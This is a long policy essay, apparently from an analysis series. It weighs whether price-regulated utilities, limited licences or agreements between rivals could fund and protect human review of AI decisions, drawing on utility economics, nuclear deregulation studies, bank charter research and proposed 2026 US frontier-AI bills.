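For AI, the closest equivalents to overhaul intervals and inspectors per airline are the number of decisions each reviewer handles, the time spent on each, and how often reviewers overrule the system. Firms could report these figures to a regulator before anything went wrong. The figures would need outside checks, because a reviewer can approve a decision without reading it, just as a tired driver could falsify a log.

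## Could a price-regulated monopoly pay for oversight?

A public utility gets an exclusive market in return for regulated prices and a duty to serve. The regulator tries to set prices that cover the firm's reasonable costs, including a fair return for investors, but leave no monopoly profit. A utility therefore has little or no monopoly profit to spend on human oversight. It can still keep people in charge if the regulator accepts their wages as a reasonable cost, because customers then cover those wages through their bills.

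### How a regulator sets the price

Jamison, in *Rate of Return*, gives the formula that regulators often use for electricity companies:

R = E + d + T + rB

R is the revenue the firm may collect in a year. E is its operating expenses, including most wages, d is depreciation (the yearly loss in value of its equipment) and T is taxes. B is the rate base, meaning the capital invested in the service minus depreciation, and r is the permitted return on that capital, which must cover interest on debt and a return to shareholders.

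The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Appendix A* (2026) applies this method to a utility with a rate base of about $1.645 billion. At a permitted return of 7.22%, the utility needs $118.7 million in annual income but was earning only $92 million. To close the $26.7 million gap, it has to collect $38.1 million more from customers, mainly because it pays tax on the extra income.

Suppose a government turned the hypothetical reviewing insurer into a utility with a million policyholders and no competitors. The insurer asks the regulator to approve spending $15 million a year on people who review its AI's decisions.

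| | Without reviewers | With reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses, including payouts | $560 million | $575 million |
| Depreciation | $8 million | $8 million |
| Taxes | $5 million | $5 million |
| 8% return on $150 million of capital | $12 million | $12 million |
| Allowed revenue | $585 million | $600 million |
| Price per policy | $585 | $600 |

Investors get $12 million with or without the reviewers, so unlike the owners in the unregulated market, they have no lasting reason to object. The monopoly still needs its exclusive market to keep out a rival charging $585.

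The regulator authorises a return but does not guarantee it, according to the Institute of Public Utilities (2018), and any costs the regulator rejects come out of that return. If the insurer hired the reviewers first and the regulator then rejected the expense, the $12 million return would become a loss of $3 million. The insurer would be unwise to pay for more oversight than the regulator had approved.

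A price-regulated monopoly can also gain by providing less oversight. Regulators set prices only periodically, so if an insurer dismissed its reviewers just after one decision and the next was three years away, it would collect $45 million for work that nobody did. The regulator could prevent this by tracking the money for reviewers in a separate account and returning any unspent amount to customers.

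### What would the regulator have to check?

Some regulators include equipment in the rate base only if buying it was prudent and it is "used and useful" in providing the service. Jamison describes similar tests for operating expenses, such as whether the service needs them and whether the company has been inefficient. The Wisconsin Public Service Commission compares a water utility's recent expenses with those of several earlier years and then considers what has changed, according to its *Revenue Requirement*. Past expenses would be a poor guide to the cost of overseeing AI, because a regulator that knows how many people an insurer once employed to decide claims still doesn't know how many the insurer needs to check a machine that decides them.

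The insurer's accounts would show that it had paid its reviewers, but not that they had any real control. To test this, the regulator could give the reviewers some claims that it knew the AI had decided wrongly, without telling them which, and count how many they overturned.

The insurer might also ask for too much money. Jamison explains that managers of regulated firms have less reason to be efficient because regulators can't fully observe their efforts. If the insurer needed 150 reviewers but asked for 300, the extra reviewers would cost its investors nothing once the regulator accepted the request. Regulators might hesitate to refuse an expense described as a safety measure, since they could be blamed for a later accident. This would make it easier to fund real oversight, but also unnecessary spending. A company that also sold products in competitive markets could list some of the engineers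 who built those products as overseers of its regulated service, so that captive customers paid their wages.

### Why might a utility prefer machines to reviewers?

The formula reimburses wages at cost but allows a return on capital. Averch and Johnson (1962) showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* that this can lead a monopoly to use an inefficient mix of capital and other inputs. If the permitted return is higher than investors need, the firm makes extra profit on every dollar it adds to its rate base.

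Suppose the insurer's investors need a 7% return and the regulator permits 8%. The insurer could replace its reviewers with an automated checking system that costs $120 million and lasts ten years. Leaving taxes aside, customers would pay about $173 million for the system over those ten years, compared with $150 million for the reviewers. Investors would receive $6.6 million more than they needed. The insurer would therefore gain by choosing the more expensive method, which also removes human control.

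Several studies in the 1970s found that electric utilities did use too much capital, according to *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987). The bias disappears if the permitted return exactly matches what investors need, but then the firm has no financial reason to hold down any of its costs. A regulator could instead add a fixed share of all spending, including wages, to the rate base. Investors would then earn the same return on a dollar spent on reviewers as on a dollar spent on machines.

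### The Bell System

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most of the US telephone network as a regulated monopoly until their break-up in 1984. Researchers at its Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 and also did work with no obvious early payoff, such as Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information. The local telephone companies helped pay for the research through fees to AT&T, and they counted those fees among the expenses used to set their regulated prices. Each customer therefore paid a little towards the research and could not switch to a company that did none.

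Bell's research is the best-known case of a protected monopoly funding work that a competitive firm would have struggled to justify. But research could also lower Bell's costs or lead to new equipment, so managers had a commercial reason to support it. They would not have that reason to fund reviewers whose work costs more than it saves.

The Bell System began replacing switchboard operators with automatic exchanges on a large scale around 1920 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. Converting a national network would have taken many years in any case, so we can't tell how much the company's protection from competition slowed the change.

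Bell's power was also a problem for other firms. In Averch and Johnson's model, a regulated company may expand into another regulated market even at a loss, because the capital it invests there raises the total profit it is allowed to earn. It can drive out rivals that have lower costs. Averch and Johnson applied the model to the telephone and telegraph industry and concluded that it helped explain how firms there behaved. Bell also restricted the use of other companies' equipment on its network until the federal regulator overruled it in 1968.

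### What happened when nuclear reactors lost price regulation?

Nuclear power allows a more careful comparison, because only some American reactors lost their protection. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* explains that regulated utilities had built most of the country's reactors and put the construction costs, including overruns, into their rate bases, so customers bore the risk. From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the 103 reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Federal safety rules stayed in place, as they had for the airlines.

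*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others. For example, if unsafe events fell from ten to six a year at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer events a year. This method removes the effect of national trends, but it assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the sales. That assumption is uncertain because states did not choose at random whether to deregulate.

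She examined initiating events (unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Unsafe events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but the results held up when she varied the method.

Hausman thinks the cost of outages explains the improvement. A reactor costs little to run once built, so an owner that sells power at market prices loses a lot of profit when the reactor stops. The owner of a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor that spends $7 on fuel per megawatt-hour and sells power at $60 would lose about $1.3 million for each day of an outage. A regulated utility could recover much of the cost of replacement power from its customers, so it had less reason to prevent faults. On this account, price regulation weakened a commercial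 reason for safety rather than paying for more of it.

Hausman points out that this incentive depends on the safety regulator's power to shut down a dangerous plant. It would not apply to an insurer whose AI wrongly rejected claims, because the insurer would keep collecting premiums. A regulator that could suspend the AI system until the insurer fixed it would create a similar incentive.

The sold reactors also produced more electricity. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly from shorter outages. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) confirmed that the sales increased output. Shorter outages could mean better management or rushed repairs, so they do not show whether safety improved. The sales also left the three largest companies with a third of US nuclear capacity.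 The new owners faced market prices but were often larger than the old ones, so some of the gains may have come from running many reactors. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that the effects of such reforms on nuclear plant reliability varied widely around the world, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai challenged the safety result. When they corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods used to study initiating events, the effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was not significant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019), in the same volume of the journal.

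Neither side found that safety got worse, but they disagree about whether it improved. Lei and Tsai's result makes the improvement in initiating events doubtful, but it doesn't directly overturn the results for fires, enforcement actions and radiation. It also counts against the argument that protection preserves safety, because if that were true, the reactors that lost protection should have had more unsafe events.

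These data cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) estimates that, with 388 reactors operating, there is a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. If American reactors carried the same average risk, 50 of them would have at most a 1.5% chance of such an accident in ten years. Even if competition had doubled that risk, the chance of no accident would still be about 97%. Researchers therefore have to assume that smaller faults rise and fall with the risk of disaster.

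Official scrutiny may matter more than how owners earn their money. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. Utilities owned nearly all of these reactors when they applied, so the reactors differed little in type of owner at that point. The correlation doesn't show that longer reviews caused the better record.

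Hausman also warned that her results might not hold for a plant close to closing, whose owner could save money by skipping repairs. This concern grew when wholesale electricity prices fell. Idaho National Laboratory reported that many reactors in deregulated markets were losing cash and estimated the shortfall at $5 to $15 per megawatt-hour. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time, that is roughly $40 million to $120 million a year. New York began paying qualifying reactors about $17 per megawatt-hour in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Challenges of Operating Nuclear Power Plants in the United States*. High market prices had encouraged careful operation, but the market did not guarantee owners the money to continue it when prices fell.

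### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Governments usually create utilities where competition would be wasteful. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two firms could, or

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of producing a given quantity. Water supply is a standard example, because a second set of pipes under the same street would add a great deal of cost and no more water.

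The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that AI may have the same structure. Training a model is expensive, but answering each question is cheap, so the average cost falls as more people use it. A popular model also gives its developer more user data, which the developer can use to improve the model and attract still more users. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman later proposed several remedies. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, *Minnesota Law Review*, 2026) lists them as utility-style regulation of prices and quality, public funding for competitors, a government-run AI service and cooperative governance. Narechania and Sitaraman have also argued that the suppliers of chips and cloud computing may be monopolies.

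Of these remedies, only utility regulation would leave a dominant firm in place and control what it does. The regulator could make human oversight one of its quality requirements and let the firm recover the cost.

Goldstein and Salib reject the premise. They compare the cost of training with the size of the market, using the example of a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run and brings in more than $10 billion. If two firms each trained such a model and shared the customers, the total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion. One firm would still be cheaper, so this example meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly. But the second training run adds only 17% to the total cost, and competition could easily make up for that through better products or lower prices.

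Goldstein and Salib also argue that rivals can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending just over $5 million to train a model much better than OpenAI's GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research. Goldstein and Salib add that user data now matters less because developers improve models mainly by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

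However, Bengio and colleagues reported that the cost of training the best models has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. If both trends continued for two years, matching today's best model would cost an eighth as much, while training the new best model would cost 12 times as much. The market could then support only one developer at the frontier, while many firms competed to sell slightly older models.

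If Goldstein and Salib are right, competition may leave AI developers with little profit to spend on oversight. They describe a possible future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep about 1% as profit. The reviewing insurer's oversight adds 2.5% to its costs. A company with a 1% margin could not afford the same increase unless its rivals had to pay for oversight too.

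Goldstein and Salib would oppose utility regulation even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. Experts disagree about which research will succeed, and Goldstein and Salib think the best way to find out is to let many companies make large bets. They would leave the market alone for now, because they think some market power rewards innovation and competitors who quickly copy the leaders soon erode it. This reasoning treats faster innovation as a benefit, but someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast for people to control might support utility regulation because it could slow innovation.

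### Obstacles to making AI a utility

Utility regulation could speed up the AI race that protection from competition was meant to slow. The standard formula ties a firm's permitted profit to the capital it has invested, so an AI developer could raise that profit by building more data centres and training larger models. Averch and Johnson described this bias towards capital in regulated firms. To prevent it, a regulator would have to limit investment as well as price.

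AI's costs also change faster than regulators usually revise prices. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) fed into its best public model in January 2025, and $1.25 for a better one that August. If the cost had fallen equally fast, a regulated price set at cost in January would have been eight times the cost by August, giving the firm a large excess profit that the regulator never intended.

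Depreciation would also be difficult, because a model that costs $1 billion to train may be out of date within a year. If the regulator spread the cost over one year, customers would pay the whole $1 billion in that year. If it chose five years, they would pay $200 million a year, mostly for a model that few people still used. A strict "used and useful" test would stop those payments, but investors might then refuse to fund the next model.

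Foreign suppliers are a more basic problem. A household can't easily buy electricity from a company with no wires to its street, but a business can download a foreign model and run it on its own computers. Giving an American AI utility an exclusive market would require banning such models, and the ban would be hard to enforce. Without one, customers could avoid paying for the utility's oversight by using a model from a developer that did less of it.

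The regulator would also depend on the developer for much of its information. It would have to judge whether safety tests were adequate and whether staff could really stop a model, but the people best able to answer those questions might work for the developer. This dependence makes regulatory capture more likely, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Nuclear regulators have been accused of this. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *US nuclear regulator lets industry write rules* (2011) summarises a ProPublica report in which critics said the US regulator was not an aggressive enough watchdog.

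Outsiders would find it harder to notice capture if there were only one AI utility. Hausman could compare reactors that utilities had sold with those they had kept, and a regulator can compare one electricity company's costs with its neighbours'. A national AI monopoly would have no domestic equivalent, so neither the regulator nor the public could easily tell whether it was spending too little or too much on oversight.

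The approach is more practical for existing utilities that use AI in their own work. An electricity network that uses AI to help control the grid already has a regulator and an established way to recover wages from customers. It also has an exclusive area, so it would not need new protection from competition. The regulator could require the network to employ people who can take over from the AI, and include their pay in customers' bills. It could also compare their workload and performance with those of staff at other networks.

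## Would licensing protect oversight or only incumbents?

An AI licence could be open to any firm that meets its conditions, like a driving licence, or capped in number, like taxi licences in some cities, which would keep some qualified firms out. Either kind could require holders to employ people with the power to stop the system. An open licence with that condition would work like a uniform mandate. Only a licence that limited entry would protect its holders from competition, and the fear of losing the resulting extra profits would give them a further reason to obey the conditions.

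### Bank charters

Economists have tested the idea that firms behave better when they have rents to lose, mainly by studying banks. From the 1930s to the 1970s, American law restricted where banks could open branches and capped the interest they could pay on deposits. A new bank also needed a charter, or licence to operate. These rules gave banks rents, and the value of a bank's expected future rents is called its charter value.

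The government also insured deposits, so most depositors had little reason to check what their bank did with the money. The bank's owners kept the gain if a risky loan paid off, while the insurance fund bore much of the loss if the bank failed. But the owners also lost the charter value if the bank failed.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked whether competition had made banks riskier by reducing this value. He studied large American bank holding companies in the 1970s and 1980s. For each one, he calculated the ratio of the market value of its assets to their value in its accounts, which is higher when investors expect the bank to earn rents. This ratio tended to fall when states let more banks compete. Banks with a higher ratio had more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors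 with money at stake thought these banks were safer.

A high share price raises both the ratio and a bank's capital at market value, so the link between them is less convincing evidence than the interest rates. Good management might also make a bank both valuable and safe. The slumps in farming, oil and property in the 1980s would have hurt banks anyway.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) set out the mechanism in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. In their model, a bank can invest prudently or gamble on assets that are worse on average but pay more when they succeed. In simplified form, it invests prudently if

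g ≤ pV

where g is the extra profit it expects this year from gambling, p is the probability that the gamble ruins it, and V is the present value of the later profits it would then lose.

Suppose a bank makes $10 million a year and its owners discount future profits at 10% a year, so those profits are worth $100 million (V). Gambling would add $8 million to this year's expected profit but carry a 10% risk of ruin. The expected loss from ruin is $10 million, which is more than the gain, so the bank invests prudently. If competition for deposits halves its profit, V falls to $50 million and the expected loss to $5 million, so the bank gambles.

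Regulators can also make owners put in more of their own money, which they would lose if the bank failed. But this capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so requiring it reduces future profits and therefore V. Hellmann and his co-authors recommended also capping deposit interest, which would create rents without limiting the number of banks.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* by letting borrowers choose how much risk to take. A bank with market power charges higher interest, so a business gains less from borrowing for a safe project with a modest return. It picks a riskier project instead, and more loans go bad. In their model, banks become safer as their number grows. Martinez-Miera and Repullo replied in 2010 that lower loan rates also reduce a bank's income from loans that are repaid, and the bank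 uses this income to cover its losses on bad loans. In their model, the risk of bank failure can fall at first as banks enter the market and then rise.

Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the business, but more likely where regulations and institutions restricted competition. A market can be concentrated because its best firms grew, so evidence that concentrated banking is stable does not support restricting entry.

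### Would an AI firm fear losing its licence?

Suppose a government licenses only two health insurers and requires both to employ people who review the AI's decisions. An insurer that complies earns a rent of $40 million a year, which is worth $400 million to owners who discount the future at 10%. Dismissing its reviewers would save $15 million a year, but the owners would lose overall if the dismissals created more than a 3.75% chance each year of losing the licence. If more insurers entered and the rent fell to $5 million a year, the owners would lose only if that chance exceeded 30%.

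A fine could replace this threat, but only up to what a firm can pay. If the insurer had no rents and $60 million in reserves, it could lose at most $60 million. The regulator would then need more than a 25% chance of catching it.

Frontier developers have something to lose even without rents, because they pay for a model before they can sell it. If a regulator refuses to approve a model that cost $1 billion to train, the developer loses the sales that would have repaid that sum. It would gain by spending $50 million on safety work that cut the chance of refusal by more than five percentage points. Licensing can therefore deter carelessness without limiting entry. But the prospect of losing $1 billion also gives the developer a reason to hide a fault it finds at the end of training.

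Banks differ from AI firms because a bank whose gamble fails runs out of money whether or not a regulator is watching. An insurer that dismisses its reviewers loses its licence only if the regulator finds out and is willing to act. If there were only two insurers, closing one would leave a million policyholders looking for cover, and the insurer would know this. Issuing fewer licences therefore makes each one more valuable to its holder but the threat to withdraw it less believable.

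A valuable licence also encourages a firm to do whatever keeps the licence, which may not require human reviewers. If an automated checker satisfied the regulator, the insurer could dismiss its reviewers and keep its rents. A developer that expected one release to win most of the market might risk losing its licence if the licence was worth less than that market share.

Boyd and De Nicoló's argument also applies to the firms that buy AI. If a protected developer charged more for its model, an insurer might employ fewer reviewers to save money, or switch to a cheaper model from a developer outside the licensing system. The banking research therefore partly supports the claim that rents encourage care, but not enough to justify limiting the number of AI firms.

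### From the 2023 proposals to Amodei's essay

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system under an independent body. Congress adopted neither idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government then grew more worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI.

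Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, revived the idea of government control over model releases in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compares frontier models with aircraft, which the FAA must certify before they can carry passengers. He proposes that a qualified outside body test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks, or reverse its release.

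Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He does not propose limiting the number of developers. He says stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

### The bills in Congress

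Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas a Senate draft described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have.

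The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires more of larger developers. The version introduced in July applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

A developer counts as "large" if it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan, and register with the government. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. It must hire an independent verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether its precautions are adequate.

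This bill requires licences for evaluators but not for developers. To register, a developer must pay a fee and provide details such as its address and main owners, but it need not prove that its models are safe. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, sale or internal use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Hashim and colleagues write that the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

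Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, as Targeted News Service reported. It would create a true licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as a way to put the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed too dangerous. Developers would be liable for harm to third parties from actions that they didn't intend their models to take. The government could also impose civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan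 AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could also limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. But apart from the Secretary's emergency powers, most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

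### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill was weaker than Amodei's essay might suggest. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that outside evaluators would assess developers but could certify themselves as qualified. The Commerce Department could not set standards for the evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

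The department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

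Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and automated AI research. He also suggests that Anthropic might want a court involved because the executive branch had targeted the company. In June, the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

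| Proposal | What it requires | Who may block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Reports from all frontier developers, audits of large ones, and continuing evaluation of very large ones | Commerce Secretary, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government testing and compliance with government standards | Commerce Secretary |
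| Anthropic's draft | Assessment by evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

### The capture objection

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". An industry with enough political influence will use the state to keep out new competitors. It can succeed because each established firm gains a great deal from the rules, while each customer loses too little to organise against them. As one test, Stigler compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks, and stricter where railroads carried freight over short distances and so competed most directly with trucks.

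AI seems to fit this theory well. A few developers stand to gain billions from weaker competition. The start-ups that a licence would exclude may not exist yet, so they cannot lobby against it. Regulators would also depend on experts from the leading developers, and even honest experts might write standards that suited their own companies' methods.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only it could easily follow. He calls the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He expects long waits for approval, which he thinks would put the US at a disadvantage to China. He also considers AI "too powerful to centralize". On this view, a licence is dangerous even if the people proposing it are sincere,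 because it would let a few companies and the government decide who can use the technology.

Rival firms have made similar accusations. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture. Meta was giving away its models, so it had its own commercial reason to oppose restrictions. IBM, which also sells AI, publicly opposed licensing that year.

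Developers of open models, which anyone can download and change, have the most to fear from licensing. A licence might require a developer to monitor how people use its model or to withdraw it if something goes wrong. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do both. But nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, so the same condition could amount to a ban on open models. The consultant Eric Miller argues in *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, that this would push businesses towards paid services such as Anthropic's. He adds that a ten-person start-up could not afford the staff to comply with complex rules.

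### Do size thresholds answer it?

According to Kahn, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or cover only the most advanced models. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, likewise says that the act applies only to a "handful of companies" (quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Miller's ten-person start-up would be exempt from all the act's requirements unless it trained a model above the computing threshold.

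The thresholds do not make the burden proportional to size. Suppose an audit and its paperwork cost $10 million a year. This would add 3% to the yearly development budget of a developer that has just reached $1 billion in spending over three years, and 0.3% for one that spends ten times as much, though the larger developer would also have to pay for continuing evaluation. This would most disadvantage companies growing fast enough to challenge the leaders. Still, $10 million is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, so it is unlikely to decide who enters the market.

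Exemptions can also reduce safety. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would not need an audit. Models below the computing threshold will also become more capable as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from later tightening, but it also prevents officials from lowering a threshold to cover a small developer that builds something dangerous.

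Anthropic's draft only partly fits the capture objection. A company that wanted to shut out its rivals would ask for expensive tests and strict approval, but the draft would make it easy to find an evaluator and hard to block a model, and would limit entry less than the other proposals. It does fit Stigler's broader claim that companies seek rules that suit them, since a weak federal law that replaced stricter state laws would benefit Anthropic. Capture can therefore weaken oversight as well as competition.

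### Which provisions would limit entry?

None of the proposals caps the number of developers. Reports, registration and audits would cost a newcomer money, but they would not let the government refuse it on the grounds that the market already had enough firms. They are mainly conditions that every covered firm must meet, so they give no firm the kind of charter value that made banks careful.

Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, could limit entry by accident. Suppose a regulator can examine 20 models a year and developers submit 30. An established developer can sell its older models while it waits, but a newcomer with its first model earns nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a plan that OpenAI published in June, argues that a release requirement is effective only if CAISI has enough staff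 and tools to keep up with every new model. It adds that, with about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. When the government had too few airline inspectors in the 1980s, it skipped inspections. An understaffed AI regulator could likewise approve models without proper tests, and then the licence would neither limit entry nor protect oversight.

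Limits on the growth of capabilities could have a stronger effect. If every developer could improve its models by at most 20% a year on some measure, a developer that started at half the leader's level would stay at half for as long as both improved at the limit. If the limit applied only to the leader, others could catch up. The SAFE AI Act would leave this choice to CAISI, so the same provision could protect the leading developer or hold it back.

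The power to block a model doesn't itself restrict entry, but an official could use it to help a favoured company. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder by requiring written evidence. Anthropic's draft makes it harder still by requiring a court's agreement, but this also slows the response to a real danger.

Limiting entry may be more useful among evaluators. Developers choose and pay their evaluators, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators who can certify themselves to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That competition would discourage careful checking. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator can lose its licence if the models it approved prove too dangerous, and this threat is stronger if the licence is profitable. The bill also protects licensed evaluators from most lawsuits over catastrophes, so the main penalty they face is losing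 the licence.

The bill's supporters nevertheless want many evaluators. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". More evaluators would mean shorter waits and lower fees, but each would have less profit to lose. The FRONTIER Act tries to keep a shortage of evaluators from holding up developers by delaying the evaluation requirement until at least a year after the first licensed evaluator can take on work. If a government assigned evaluators to developers, it could license many without letting developers pick the most lenient.

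The SAFE AI Act's power to require human oversight bears more directly than the other provisions on whether people stay in charge. If CAISI applied it to every frontier developer, it would be a uniform mandate and would not depend on rents. But the three bills address the companies that build frontier models, so an insurer that bought an approved model could still dismiss the people who review its decisions.

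## May competitors agree to slow down or keep safeguards?

If no law binds every AI developer, rivals could try to bind one another by agreement. A joint promise to slow down would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. But in the United States, competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, even if they sincerely fear a disaster. Agreements about how to test a model carry much less legal risk than agreements about when to build or release one.

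### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons for making them. Price-fixing is one of these, and limiting output is another, because it has the same effect on prices. With the earlier demand curve, P = 100 − Q, competing firms with a unit cost of 60 sell 40 units at 60. If they agree to sell only 20 between them, the price rises to 80, even if they never discuss prices.

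The antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, because rival developers would agree to stop work on new models and keep them off the market. If a court classed the pause as an output restriction, the dangers of AI would not affect the verdict.

The companies might do little better under the rule of reason because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was harmful.

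The engineers' defence closely resembles the case for protecting firms that keep people in charge of AI, since both depend on the claim that price competition makes firms drop careful work because it is expensive. Courts can accept a safety rule that makes a market work better, for example by giving customers reliable information, but they are unlikely to accept that an industry is too dangerous for competition.

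Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with frontier AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the developers. Harm to third parties hardly distinguishes AI from engineering, since most people who cross a bridge did not hire its designer. The scale of the harm distinguishes AI better, but a developer could not count on a court accepting that argument.

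### Three designs for a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

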